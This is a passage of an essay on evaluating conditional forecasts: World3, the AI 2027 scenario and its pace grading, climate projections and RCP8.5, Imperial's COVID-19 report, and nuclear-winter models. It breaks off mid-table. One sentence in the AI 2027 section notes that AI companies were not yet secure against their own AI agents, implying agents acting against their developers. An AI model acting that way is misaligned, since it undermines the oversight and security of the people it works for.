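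Some critics also thought that the team underestimated human inventiveness. Herrington points to the CT scenario, in which declines occur even though technology improves by 4% a year. But that result comes from the disputed model, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the equations. The evidence from outside the model is mixed. Nebel and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Ugo Bardi, who found that extraction technology still lagged behind what the early critics had expected. But Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, has conceded that fossil fuels turned out to be more plentiful than BAU assumed.

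### Paths that agree until the peak

Two scenarios can fit the data equally well and still end very differently. Suppose people use 1 unit of a resource this year, and their use grows by 3% a year until half the stock is gone and then declines. If the stock is 1,000 units, use peaks after about 94 years. If it is 2,000 units, use peaks after about 116 years. Until the earlier peak, both stocks produce the same consumption figures, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however accurate the figures are.

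Herrington found that several World3 scenarios barely diverge before 2020, and that they separate later in World3-03 than in the 1972 version. She could therefore say that growth would probably stop within a decade or so, but not whether a collapse would follow. The two scenarios that fitted best were comprehensive technology (CT), which ends in a moderate decline, and the second business-as-usual scenario (BAU2), which ends in collapse. Averaging them wouldn't give a sensible forecast, because the model isn't linear.

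Checkers need evidence about the hidden quantity itself, such as geological estimates of the stock, to tell such scenarios apart before the peak. This evidence is poor where it matters most. *Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015), an earlier recalibration, singles out non-renewable resources and persistent pollution as hard to assess with the available data.

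The poor fit of the stabilized world (SW) scenario is more informative, but mostly about policy. Herrington's version assumes that governments and families change their priorities from 2002. They didn't, so the gap between SW and the data is not evidence that such a change would be ineffective.

Nebel and colleagues thought the turning point might already be visible. Growth in industrial production had slowed, the Human Development Index began to fall in 2019 and the education index in 2021, and the world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. But the Covid-19 pandemic could explain most of this, and they acknowledged that World3 can't reproduce such short-term shocks. A pandemic's effects should reverse within a few years, whereas a World3 collapse should continue. A few more years of these data could therefore be stronger evidence than the previous 50 years.

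Comparing the projected path with later data stops being useful once a collapse is under way. Nebel and colleagues say the recalibrated model is valid only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse and the old relationships would no longer hold.

### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

AI forecasters have used rescaling instead of refitting. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to the end of 2027. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming, and during 2027 its AI systems advance from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The authors call this advance takeoff. They included many numbers so that readers could check the scenario. Their modal year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2027, and their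 medians were somewhat later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) grades the scenario's predictions for 2025. It gives each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It then averages the multipliers within categories, such as computing power, and combines the categories. The overall result was between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the kind of average, which the paper summarises as roughly 65%.

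In the scenario, takeoff starts 1.75 years after publication and ends 2.75 years after it. Dividing both by 0.65 to rescale the calendar gives 2.7 and 4.2 years, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

A checker can calculate one multiplier by dividing the actual gain on a benchmark by the predicted gain. For SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real programming problems, the scenario projected a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The gain was 2.5 points instead of 13, so the multiplier is about a fifth.

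Even this simple calculation depends on which score is counted. A reader of wingspan's *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* noted that Anthropic had claimed 80.2% when its model used extra computing power to make several attempts in parallel. Counting that score would raise the result from about a fifth of the predicted gain to 63%.

Another option is to compare dates instead of gains. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and its authors predicted that leading companies would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI had reached that value by October, so the rise took between two and three times as long as they predicted. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

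### How the choices change the result

The predictions were averaged by category because 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. The plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%.

As an invented example, suppose all 7 predictions about computing power have a pace of 1, and the other 8, divided among four categories, have a pace of 0.5. The average over the 15 predictions is 0.73, but the average over the five categories is 0.6. The stated reason for preferring categories is sensible. The main uncertainty in the forecast is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, so seven predictions about the amount shouldn't dominate the result. Those seven also tend to succeed or fail together, as the 20 regions of one country did in the climate study. But giving every category equal weight is also a judgement, and a different set of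 categories would give a different number.

The choice makes a difference of many months. This table shows when takeoff would happen if the calendar were simply rescaled, without the authors' allowance for slowdowns:

| Pace | Source of the figure | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest of the category averages | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Headline result | December 2027 | June 2029 |
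| 75% | Average of individual predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

To grade their forecast of METR's time horizon, the forecasters had to choose between their original graph and a run of their model. The graph contained an error, and its curve rose faster than a central run of the model with the same arrival date. The 80% time horizon for coding was moving at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the graph and 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model run.

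Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the authors published. For judging whether the model works, 1.04 is the better figure, because the drawing error didn't affect the model. The authors reported both.

A forecast for a given end date can also imply more than one path. For the end of 2026, a central run of the 2025 model at the scenario's speed gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, while a similar run of the authors' newer model gives about a year, roughly 17 times as long. An actual horizon of three months would be well ahead of the first path and well behind the second.

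The grade for uplift, which is how many times more people produce with AI help than without it, suffers from a poor starting estimate. Suppose a forecaster estimates uplift at 1.3 and predicts 1.6 a year later, then learns that it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3 over that year. Uplift has risen by two-thirds of the predicted amount, but measuring from her original estimate shows no progress. A similar problem arose here after publication, when METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source programmers took longer with AI tools than without, and the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about where they had originally put the start. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

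Outsiders also reached different conclusions. In 2025 wingspan judged that AI agents were behind the scenario's schedule, while *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress that autumn only about a month behind. Falling one month behind over six months means progress at about 83% of the scenario's pace.

### The August 2026 regrade

Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The increase from 65% may not be an acceleration, because they had also changed the list of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They left out the prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data, and they split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems.

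Removing one low result can raise an average a lot. If one prediction has a pace of 0.2 and four others have 0.75, the average is 0.64. Removing the low one raises it to 0.75, even though nothing has sped up. Removing the computing predictions may have had the opposite effect, since most of them were on schedule. A checker would have to grade the same predictions at both dates to find out how much the pace changed.

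Dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed of progress, because a missed score from mid-2025 is weak evidence about 2026. It makes less sense for judging how accurate the scenario was, since that judgment should include every miss.

The story itself also has to be checked, and the authors judged it more favorably in February than in August. In February they found most of the qualitative predictions on pace. As they had expected, AI agents had become useful to programmers but had struggled to attract ordinary users. Their main miss was the top company's lead, which they had predicted would be 3–9 months but estimated in February at 0–2 months. They admitted that some successes were easy because the predictions were already true at publication.

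By August the scenario had larger misses. In it, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. They doubted that the real companies were this secure, since Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

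The forecasters said their biggest error was predicting more public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader objected that they mostly hear from people already interested in AI. The objection is a good one, and replacing a measure after an unwelcome result would defeat the purpose of naming it in advance. But public attention doesn't make AI systems more capable, so there is a reasonable case for leaving it out of an estimate of technical progress.

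### Forecasters who grade themselves

Authors who grade their own forecasts know best what they meant, but they also have a reputation to protect. They decide which sentences count as predictions, which data to use and how to combine the results. The AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet with every numerical prediction and its outcome, so anyone can redo the calculation with other choices. In February it also chose a lower headline figure over the more flattering 75% or 84%, which is some evidence against deliberate bias.

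State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) sets out the rules by which the annual report grades its own predictions. The authors never edit a prediction's wording after publication, and they explain every verdict. They also tell readers to be suspicious of partial successes. In 2026 they recorded 2 hits, 5 partial successes and 3 misses, a success rate of 20% or 70% depending on whether partial successes count.

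A forecaster could remove much of this freedom by publishing the list of predictions, the data sources and the formula for the average along with the forecast, and asking someone else to grade the predictions. Some would still be hard to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* points out that nobody can grade a claim that an AI system is "aligned" (that it reliably has the intended goals) the way they grade a benchmark score.

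### Measuring pace before a takeoff

The pace multiplier has the same weakness as the World3 comparisons. The most important claim in *AI 2027* is that progress will accelerate sharply once AI systems can automate coding and then AI research. Someone who expects steady progress could have made much the same predictions for 2025, so confirming them does little to show which view is right.

Rescaling the projected timeline also can't show whether takeoff will happen, because it changes only the date. A pace of 65%, for example, moves the takeoff later but keeps it in the forecast, even if it will never happen. The AI Futures Project says that even by the end of 2026, it will probably be difficult to be highly confident about whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

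People can also agree on benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI notes that a forecaster may expect human-level AI to arrive late because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because she expects slow progress on them. She would treat a pace of 1 on every benchmark as weak evidence of a coming takeoff.

Measurements of uplift in AI research bear more directly on the disagreement, because the predicted acceleration depends on AI systems speeding up that research. The scenario has uplift in AI software research reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff gave a median uplift of 2 for coding. The project thinks this implies much less uplift for research as a whole, because researchers also have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

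## Separating a wrong assumption from a wrong model

World3's stabilized world scenario fitted the later data badly because governments and families never made the changes it assumed. Any conditional forecast can miss this way, including an AI timeline that assumes no slowdown in development. A checker has to test the assumed condition and the response that the model calculates from it separately.

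Climate projections are the best example of this. The condition is the forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. The response is how much the planet warms for a given forcing. McKitrick (2020), a critic of the test described below, divides projections the same way, noting that the emissions behind the forcing come from social and economic projections outside the climate model.

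### The ratio test

Suppose a model projected 1.0°C of warming for 2.0 units of forcing. The table gives three ways the world could have turned out.

| | Forcing | Warming (°C) | Warming per unit | What the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | |
| World 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | The input |
| World 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | The response |
| World 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Both |

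In World 1 the projection was 25% too warm, but the model's response to forcing was right, and it would have projected 0.8°C with the correct forcing. In World 3 the temperature projection was exactly right only because two errors cancelled.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, express the ratio as an implied transient climate response, or roughly the warming expected by the time a gradual rise in carbon dioxide has doubled its concentration:

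implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing)

Here 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, so a ratio of 0.5 gives 1.85°C of warming. The calculation leaves out volcanic forcing because an eruption changes the forcing suddenly, while the temperature takes time to respond.

The test is useful for deciding whether to trust the model's next run. It is less useful to someone who planned a reservoir around the original temperature forecast, because that forecast was wrong whether the error came from the assumption or the model.

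### Fifty years of climate projections

Hausfather and colleagues searched for early papers that projected both temperature and forcing. They found 14 projections in 11 papers from 1970 to 1993, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They compared each of the 17 projections with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that came first. As in Turner's comparisons, nobody could have tuned the models to these later data.

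A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. On the ratio of temperature to forcing, 14 were consistent.

The count rose from 10 to 14 because five projections that had failed on temperature passed on the ratio, while a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell passed on temperature but failed on the ratio. Several models of the 1970s resembled World 3. In these models the atmosphere adjusted instantly to forcing, which made the response too strong because it ignored the heat that the ocean absorbs. The models also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. These errors offset each other, so the temperatures came out about right.

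Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both temperature and the ratio, so correcting for the inputs didn't make the typical projection more accurate. Part of the rise from 10 to 14 may come from uncertainty about the real forcing, which widens the error bars and makes the comparison easier to pass. For example, the skill score for the IPCC's 2001 projection could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98 on the ratio.

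Still, a score of 0.69 over several decades is good for models this simple, and some projections were too high and others too low. One of the researchers works at the NASA institute that produced some of the projections, but the team published its data and code.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

James Hansen's climate projections became famous through his testimony to the US Congress. He and his colleagues ran one climate model with three emissions scenarios. Emissions grew fast in Scenario A, and governments cut them drastically in Scenario C. Scenario B fell in between, and they called it "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

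| Scenario | Forcing compared with observations | Skill on temperature | Skill on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grew 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Grew 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and critics have often cited it as a failure. Its assumed forcing was about 27% too high. Correcting for that leaves the model about 21% too warm (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21), so the wrong input explains most of the error. Part of the rest comes from comparing different measurements. The modeled trend uses air temperature everywhere, while the observed trend uses water temperature over the sea, which lowers it by about 7%. Allowing for that leaves an excess of about 13%, well within the uncertainty.

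The carbon dioxide assumptions in Scenarios A and B were close to what happened. The error in the forcing came mostly from methane and halocarbons, a group of gases that includes the CFCs, which governments had agreed in 1987 to cut because they destroy ozone. A climate modeller could hardly have calculated the effect of that agreement from physics.

Scenario C shows a weakness in the ratio test. Of the three scenarios, it looks best on temperature and worst on the ratio, although all three use the same model. The ocean takes decades to catch up with a rise in forcing, so when the forcing levels off, the temperature keeps rising and the ratio becomes too high. When the forcing rises very fast, the ratio is too low for the same reason. The test works only if the assumed forcing grew at roughly the real rate. If an assumption was badly wrong, the checker has to rerun the model with the real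 inputs.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Many climate modellers have made projections conditional on RCP8.5, a pathway of future greenhouse gas concentrations. The 8.5 is its radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre, and a later version, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same level. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, traces these high-end scenarios to 2007, when the IPCC wanted a set that would span the range of scenarios already published.

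*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) describes how the RCP8.5 scenario was chosen. Its designers took it from around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. That seemed less far-fetched then than now, because global emissions had just grown by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive.

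If a scenario is at the 90th percentile of a set, that doesn't mean the world has a 10% chance of exceeding it. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that the scenarios were not designed to be equally likely. If a research group published five more scenarios with heavy coal use, RCP8.5 would fall to a lower percentile, but the world would be no more likely to burn the coal.

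Many researchers who used the scenario called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of doing nothing. They treated a conditional forecast as an unconditional one, though nobody had estimated how likely its assumptions were. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reefs, uses the label, for example. Hausfather, Peters and Forster blame the mistake on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

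Critics questioned as early as 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the RCP8.5 scenario. Its total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total, and they found that it also best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters objected that milder scenarios matched fossil fuel emissions better. RCP8.5 had too much CO2 from fossil fuels and too little from land use, so its accurate total was another case of cancelling errors. In their *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm and colleagues insisted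 that total emissions were the right measure, whatever their source.

Comparing total emissions is reasonable for warming up to 2050, because the climate responds to the total. But a match over 15 years is weak evidence about 2100. Suppose emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year on two paths, staying flat on one and growing by 1% a year on the other. After 15 years the totals differ by only 7%, but after 80 years the second path has more than twice the yearly emissions of the first. By then the difference depends mostly on how much fossil fuel people burn, and RCP8.5's figure for that was already too high.

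### The 2026 scenarios

Climate modelling groups run a shared set of scenarios every six or seven years, and IPCC reports draw on the results. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the newest set in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They dropped SSP5-8.5 because its emissions "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. Their new High scenario has emissions as high as they consider plausible if governments roll back climate policies. The Medium scenario assumes policies stay as they were in 2025.

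Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, put the old and new emissions through the same simple climate model:

| | SSP5-8.5 | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| CO₂ emitted in 2100, billion tonnes | 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Median warming by 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

Because the climate model is the same in every column, the drop from 4.7°C to 3.3°C is due entirely to the change in scenario. It is not evidence about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Donald Trump nevertheless announced that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. RealClimate replied that the new scenarios had been planned for years and that each round of modelling gets a new set.

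The new set of scenarios also depends on judgement. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility subjective, give no probabilities, and acknowledge that the future could fall outside their range. They warn against treating the Medium scenario as the most likely, which would repeat the mistake people made with RCP8.5.

### Which impact estimates weaken

An estimate of climate impacts loses support if its date or probability depended on RCP8.5 being the expected path, as in "losses of 25% by 2100 under business as usual". Kotz and colleagues' estimates of end-of-century damages were open to this objection as well as the one about Uzbekistan.

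Estimates of the losses at a given amount of warming are still supported when the expected warming falls. Suppose a study projected losses of 5% at 2°C, 10% at 3°C and 25% at 4.7°C, and its headline figure was 25%. A reader who now expects 2.9°C, as in the Medium scenario, can still use these estimates, but should replace the headline figure with a loss of a little under 10%. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC has raised its assessment of the risks at any given level of warming, so some of the loss estimates may need to rise even as the expected temperature falls.

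The conversion doesn't work for every impact. Ocean acidification depends on carbon dioxide itself, and sea level depends on how long the warming lasts, so two paths that reach 3°C at different times won't have the same effects on a reef or a coast.

Estimates for the next few decades change less, since the scenarios have had little time to separate. High temperatures remain possible because the climate may warm more than the median estimate. The High scenario's 5–95% range for 2100 is 2.6–4.4°C, and the *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the programme that coordinates the modelling, confirms that warming could exceed 4°C. Warming in the High scenario continues after 2100 and roughly matches the old RCP8.5 by 2150. Someone designing a sea wall to last 150 years therefore has less reason to be reassured than someone valuing a 30-year mortgage. In the Netherlands, PBL's *New Global Climate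 Scenarios* (2026) advised planners to keep using the country's existing climate scenarios, since both ends of their range remain possible.

### Imperial College's COVID-19 report

Emissions fell below RCP8.5 partly because people acted on warnings about climate change. A forecast can be self-defeating in this way, when it prompts the action that stops it from coming true. The best-known recent example is a report by Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London, published on 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown. They projected deaths from COVID-19 under different conditions:

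| Condition | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in people's behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation, such as isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing by the over-70s | About 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |

Ferguson and colleagues called the first condition unlikely. They recommended suppression, meaning measures strict enough to make infections fall, and most rich countries soon attempted it. Britain recorded roughly 40,000 to 55,000 deaths in the first wave, depending on how officials counted them. Neither condition in the table had come about, yet critics compared the recorded deaths with 510,000 and called the model a failure.

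The later death totals can also mislead, by making the model look more successful than the evidence supports. By 2023 COVID-19 had killed more than 200,000 people in Britain and more than a million in the United States, close to the mitigated projections. But these deaths came in several waves over three years, with lockdowns, new variants and vaccines that the mitigated scenario didn't include.

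The model assumed that about 0.9% of infections would be fatal and that 81% of people would catch the virus if nobody did anything. Helen Ward and colleagues tested more than 100,000 adults in England for antibodies and found that about 6% had been infected by the end of June 2020. They estimated the fatality rate at about 0.9% outside care homes and higher with care homes included, so the assumed rate held up reasonably well. The 81% was never tested because the epidemic stopped far short of it.

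Ken Rice and colleagues reran the model with the measures that Britain actually took. They reported in the *BMJ* in 2020 that it would have forecast the first wave well with a starting reproduction number of about 3.5, rather than the 2.4 that Ferguson and colleagues had used. The reproduction number is the average number of people each case infects. The rerun suggests that the input was wrong but the model was usable. It is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because Rice and colleagues knew the outcome when they chose 3.5. The correction also goes against the critics, since a higher reproduction number would have raised the model's forecast of deaths without any measures.

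It is harder to establish how many deaths the lockdowns themselves prevented. Seth Flaxman and colleagues, many of them also at Imperial, estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that government measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May. Their model assumed that transmission changed when governments acted, so the estimate includes the effect of anything people did voluntarily at about the same time, which could be large. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by 60%, and legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of this.

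Sweden had no general lockdown, and about 6,000 people there had died of Covid-19 by the end of August 2020. The death rate projected for an unmitigated epidemic in Britain would have implied around 80,000 deaths in Sweden. The difference counts against the claim that only a lockdown could have prevented the projected deaths. It doesn't test the unmitigated projection, because Sweden restricted gatherings and many Swedes stayed at home.

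### When "it was averted" is a testable claim

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecaster can always say that someone prevented it. How much its absence counts against her depends on what people did.

Suppose a forecaster warns that a dam will fail this winter unless engineers repair it. If she is right about the danger, the dam has a 90% chance of failing without repairs and a 20% chance with them. If she is wrong, it will stand either way. If nobody repairs the dam and it survives, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.1, or 10, against her. If engineers repair it and it survives, the ratio is only 1/0.8, or 1.25. She keeps most of her credibility but gains none, because a repaired dam is at least as likely to survive if it was never in danger. After five separate warnings of this kind, each followed by repairs and no failure, the ratio against her would be about 3.

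Better evidence has to come from something other than the outcome. For a repaired dam, the engineers may have found a crack, or similar dams that nobody repaired may have failed. For an epidemic, researchers can check whether infections fell after people changed their behaviour, by how much, and whether they fell later in places that acted later. They can also rerun the original model with the measures that were actually taken, as Rice and colleagues did. Each of these checks could have counted against the forecast, so the claim that the disaster was averted can be tested.

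When a forecaster says her forecast failed because people acted to prevent the catastrophe, this is an excuse if she added that condition afterwards, or if the action was too small or too late to have made the difference. It is also an excuse if places that took no action escaped as well and she can't explain why.

Saying that climate policy and cheap clean energy have saved the world from RCP8.5 implies that they avoided about 1.7°C of warming by 2100, the gap between that scenario and the current-policy path. Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute only about 0.7°C to real progress, because the average baseline scenario led to about 3.5°C and RCP8.5 was never the expected path. They concede that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. But two other organisations had published baselines of 3.5°C and 3.6°C before governments signed the Paris climate agreement in April 2016, so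 the 3.5°C starting point wasn't chosen after the fact.

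## Comparing rival models when no test is possible

Rice and colleagues could rerun Imperial's model because the epidemic had happened. Nobody has fought a war with hundreds of nuclear weapons, so nobody can compare a forecast of nuclear winter with an outcome. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight and severely cool the Earth's surface for years. Scientists published the first detailed forecast in 1983. Others weakened it within three years, a third group revived it in 2007, and two camps have argued over it since 2018.

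A checker can still split such a forecast into its causal links, find the links on which the models disagree, and look for evidence about those. The forecast describes what would happen if there were a war. As with climate scenarios, how likely the war is and what effects it would have are separate questions.

### The causal chain

The US National Academies report *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how nuclear explosions can lead to crop failures. Explosions ignite their targets, the fires turn some of the fuel into soot, and hot air carries the soot upwards. How long the soot stays in the air depends on the height it reaches. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain removes most particles within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 km up at the poles and as high as 20 km at the equator, is so dry that particles can stay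 there for years. Soot at that height blocks sunlight, the surface cools and crops fail.

Most of the chain can be written as a product. The values in this example are invented except the last, which is the National Academies' scale factor for small amounts of soot.

| Link | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 cities | 100 fires |
| Area burned | 10 km² per fire | 1,000 km² |
| Fuel burned | 200,000 tonnes per km² | 200 million tonnes |
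| Soot produced | 2% of the fuel | 4 million tonnes |
| Height | 80% reaches the upper troposphere | 3.2 million tonnes |
| Cooling | 0.27°C per million tonnes | 0.86°C |

If any one of these values is three times too high, the true cooling is a third as large, or 0.29°C. A well-understood climate model therefore can't make up for a bad guess about fuel.

Suppose four of the links are each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3 to the power √4, or 9. If they all go the same way, the factor is 3⁴, or 81. The errors in a nuclear winter forecast are more correlated than they look, because several links depend on how much fuel a city contains. More fuel produces more soot and a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher.

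The product leaves out how long the soot stays aloft, which mostly affects how long the cooling lasts. Researchers describe this with the e-folding time, the time the soot takes to fall to about 37% of its initial amount. For the same 5 million tonnes of soot, the National Academies report an e-folding time of 2–3 years in one climate model and about 8 years in another. Five years after the war, about 14% of the soot would remain with an e-folding time of 2.5 years, and about 54% with one of 8 years.

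### Where the response isn't proportional

Multiplying by 0.27°C works only for small wars. If a layer of smoke blocks half the sunlight, a second layer like it blocks half of what is left, so three layers block 87.5%, not 150%. The National Academies fitted a curve to the published simulations. With the constants combined and rounded, it is

loss of sunlight = 123.1 − 124.3 × e^(−0.0276m)

where m is the soot in the stratosphere in the second year, in millions of tonnes, and the loss is in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Tripling the soot from 3.5 to 10.5 million tonnes nearly triples the loss, from 10 to 30. Tripling it from 30 to 90 million tonnes raises the loss only from 69 to 113.

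A threefold error in the soot estimate therefore matters less for the largest wars than for regional ones. The upper part of the curve is also less certain because it relies mainly on one set of simulations.

### From nuclear winter to autumn and back

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues published the 1983 forecast in *Science*. They estimated that a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union would produce 225 million tonnes of smoke and land temperatures of −15 to −25°C. Their climate model was a single column of air above dry land, with no winds, seasons or oceans. They acknowledged that heat from the oceans would make the cooling milder, especially near coasts.

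In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider revised the estimates of the cooling and of how long the smoke would stay aloft, using a three-dimensional model in which the oceans supplied heat, winds left gaps in the smoke, and rain washed much of it out. The estimated summer cooling over land fell to something on the order of 10°C, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider thought the most apocalyptic conclusions were now very unlikely, but they still expected crop failures that could starve people far from the fighting. They had learned nothing new about how cities burn, so the forecast weakened entirely because of changes to its later steps.

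In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues revived the forecast for a different war. Their paper, *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, examined 100 Hiroshima-size bombs dropped on cities in the subtropics, with less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenal. They estimated 5 million tonnes of soot and a global cooling of about 1.25°C. Two parts of the forecast had changed. New estimates of the fuel in modern cities gave more soot per bomb, and the model extended high enough into the atmosphere to simulate sunlight heating the soot and lifting it far into the stratosphere, where it lasted for years.

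They also reran the superpower war with 150 million tonnes of soot and found a cooling of 7–8°C that lasted for years. According to *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), this was the first such study to simulate the circulation of both air and ocean, and the first to cover a full decade. The paper lists the amount of smoke and how high it rises as important uncertainties. Michael Mills and colleagues repeated the regional war in 2014 with a fuller model that, according to UCAR's *Regional nuclear war would have global reach* (2014), included atmospheric chemistry, oceans, land and sea ice. The result was again a cooling of more than 1°C.

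### The Los Alamos study

All these studies assumed that the soot reached the upper atmosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, tried to calculate whether it would. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke for the same 100-bomb war. They found small, brief temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

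The models differed more in how much soot reached the stratosphere than in how much the fires produced. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) puts the Los Alamos total at about 4 million tons, close to the earlier 5 million. According to the National Academies, only about 0.8 million tonnes, roughly a fifth of the Los Alamos total, entered the stratosphere.

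Robock and colleagues replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was unrealistic. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos had based it on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city, and had simulated only the first 40 minutes. Reisner's group stood by its conclusion in *Reply to comment by Robock et al* (2019). They had tried denser fuel and argued that it burns poorly when too little oxygen gets in.

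A checker can find where the models disagree by swapping one link at a time between them. The published runs already include the most useful swap, in which the Los Alamos group put 5 million tonnes of soot into their climate model and got about the same cooling as Mills and Toon. The National Academies give the combined result as 1.4°C, plus or minus 0.2°C. The groups used closely related climate models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Still, it shows that they disagree about the fire and the smoke plume, and hardly at all about the peak cooling from a given amount of soot.

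A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, varied the disputed link. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues simulated individual smoke plumes and fed the results into a global model. ZME Science reports that simulated fires in dense city centres cooled the world by 1–1.5°C, while suburban fires had little or no effect. The earlier results are less contradictory than they seem, because each may be roughly right for the kind of fire it assumed. It is still unclear which kind a real war would start.

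Some observers explain the dispute by who employs the scientists. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university researchers have generally found severe cooling and weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a military posture that nuclear winter would undermine. Their assumptions therefore deserve close examination, as do those of scientists who hope their results will discourage nuclear war. But we can't tell from scientists' employers or motives which fire simulation is wrong, and the Livermore result for dense cities doesn't fit the pattern Ross describes.

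### From cooling to famine

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues extended the chain to food. They put the temperature, sunlight and rainfall from earlier climate simulations into models of crops and fisheries, then estimated how many people each country could feed. The table gives four of their cases.

| Soot, million tonnes | People who would starve by the end of the second year |
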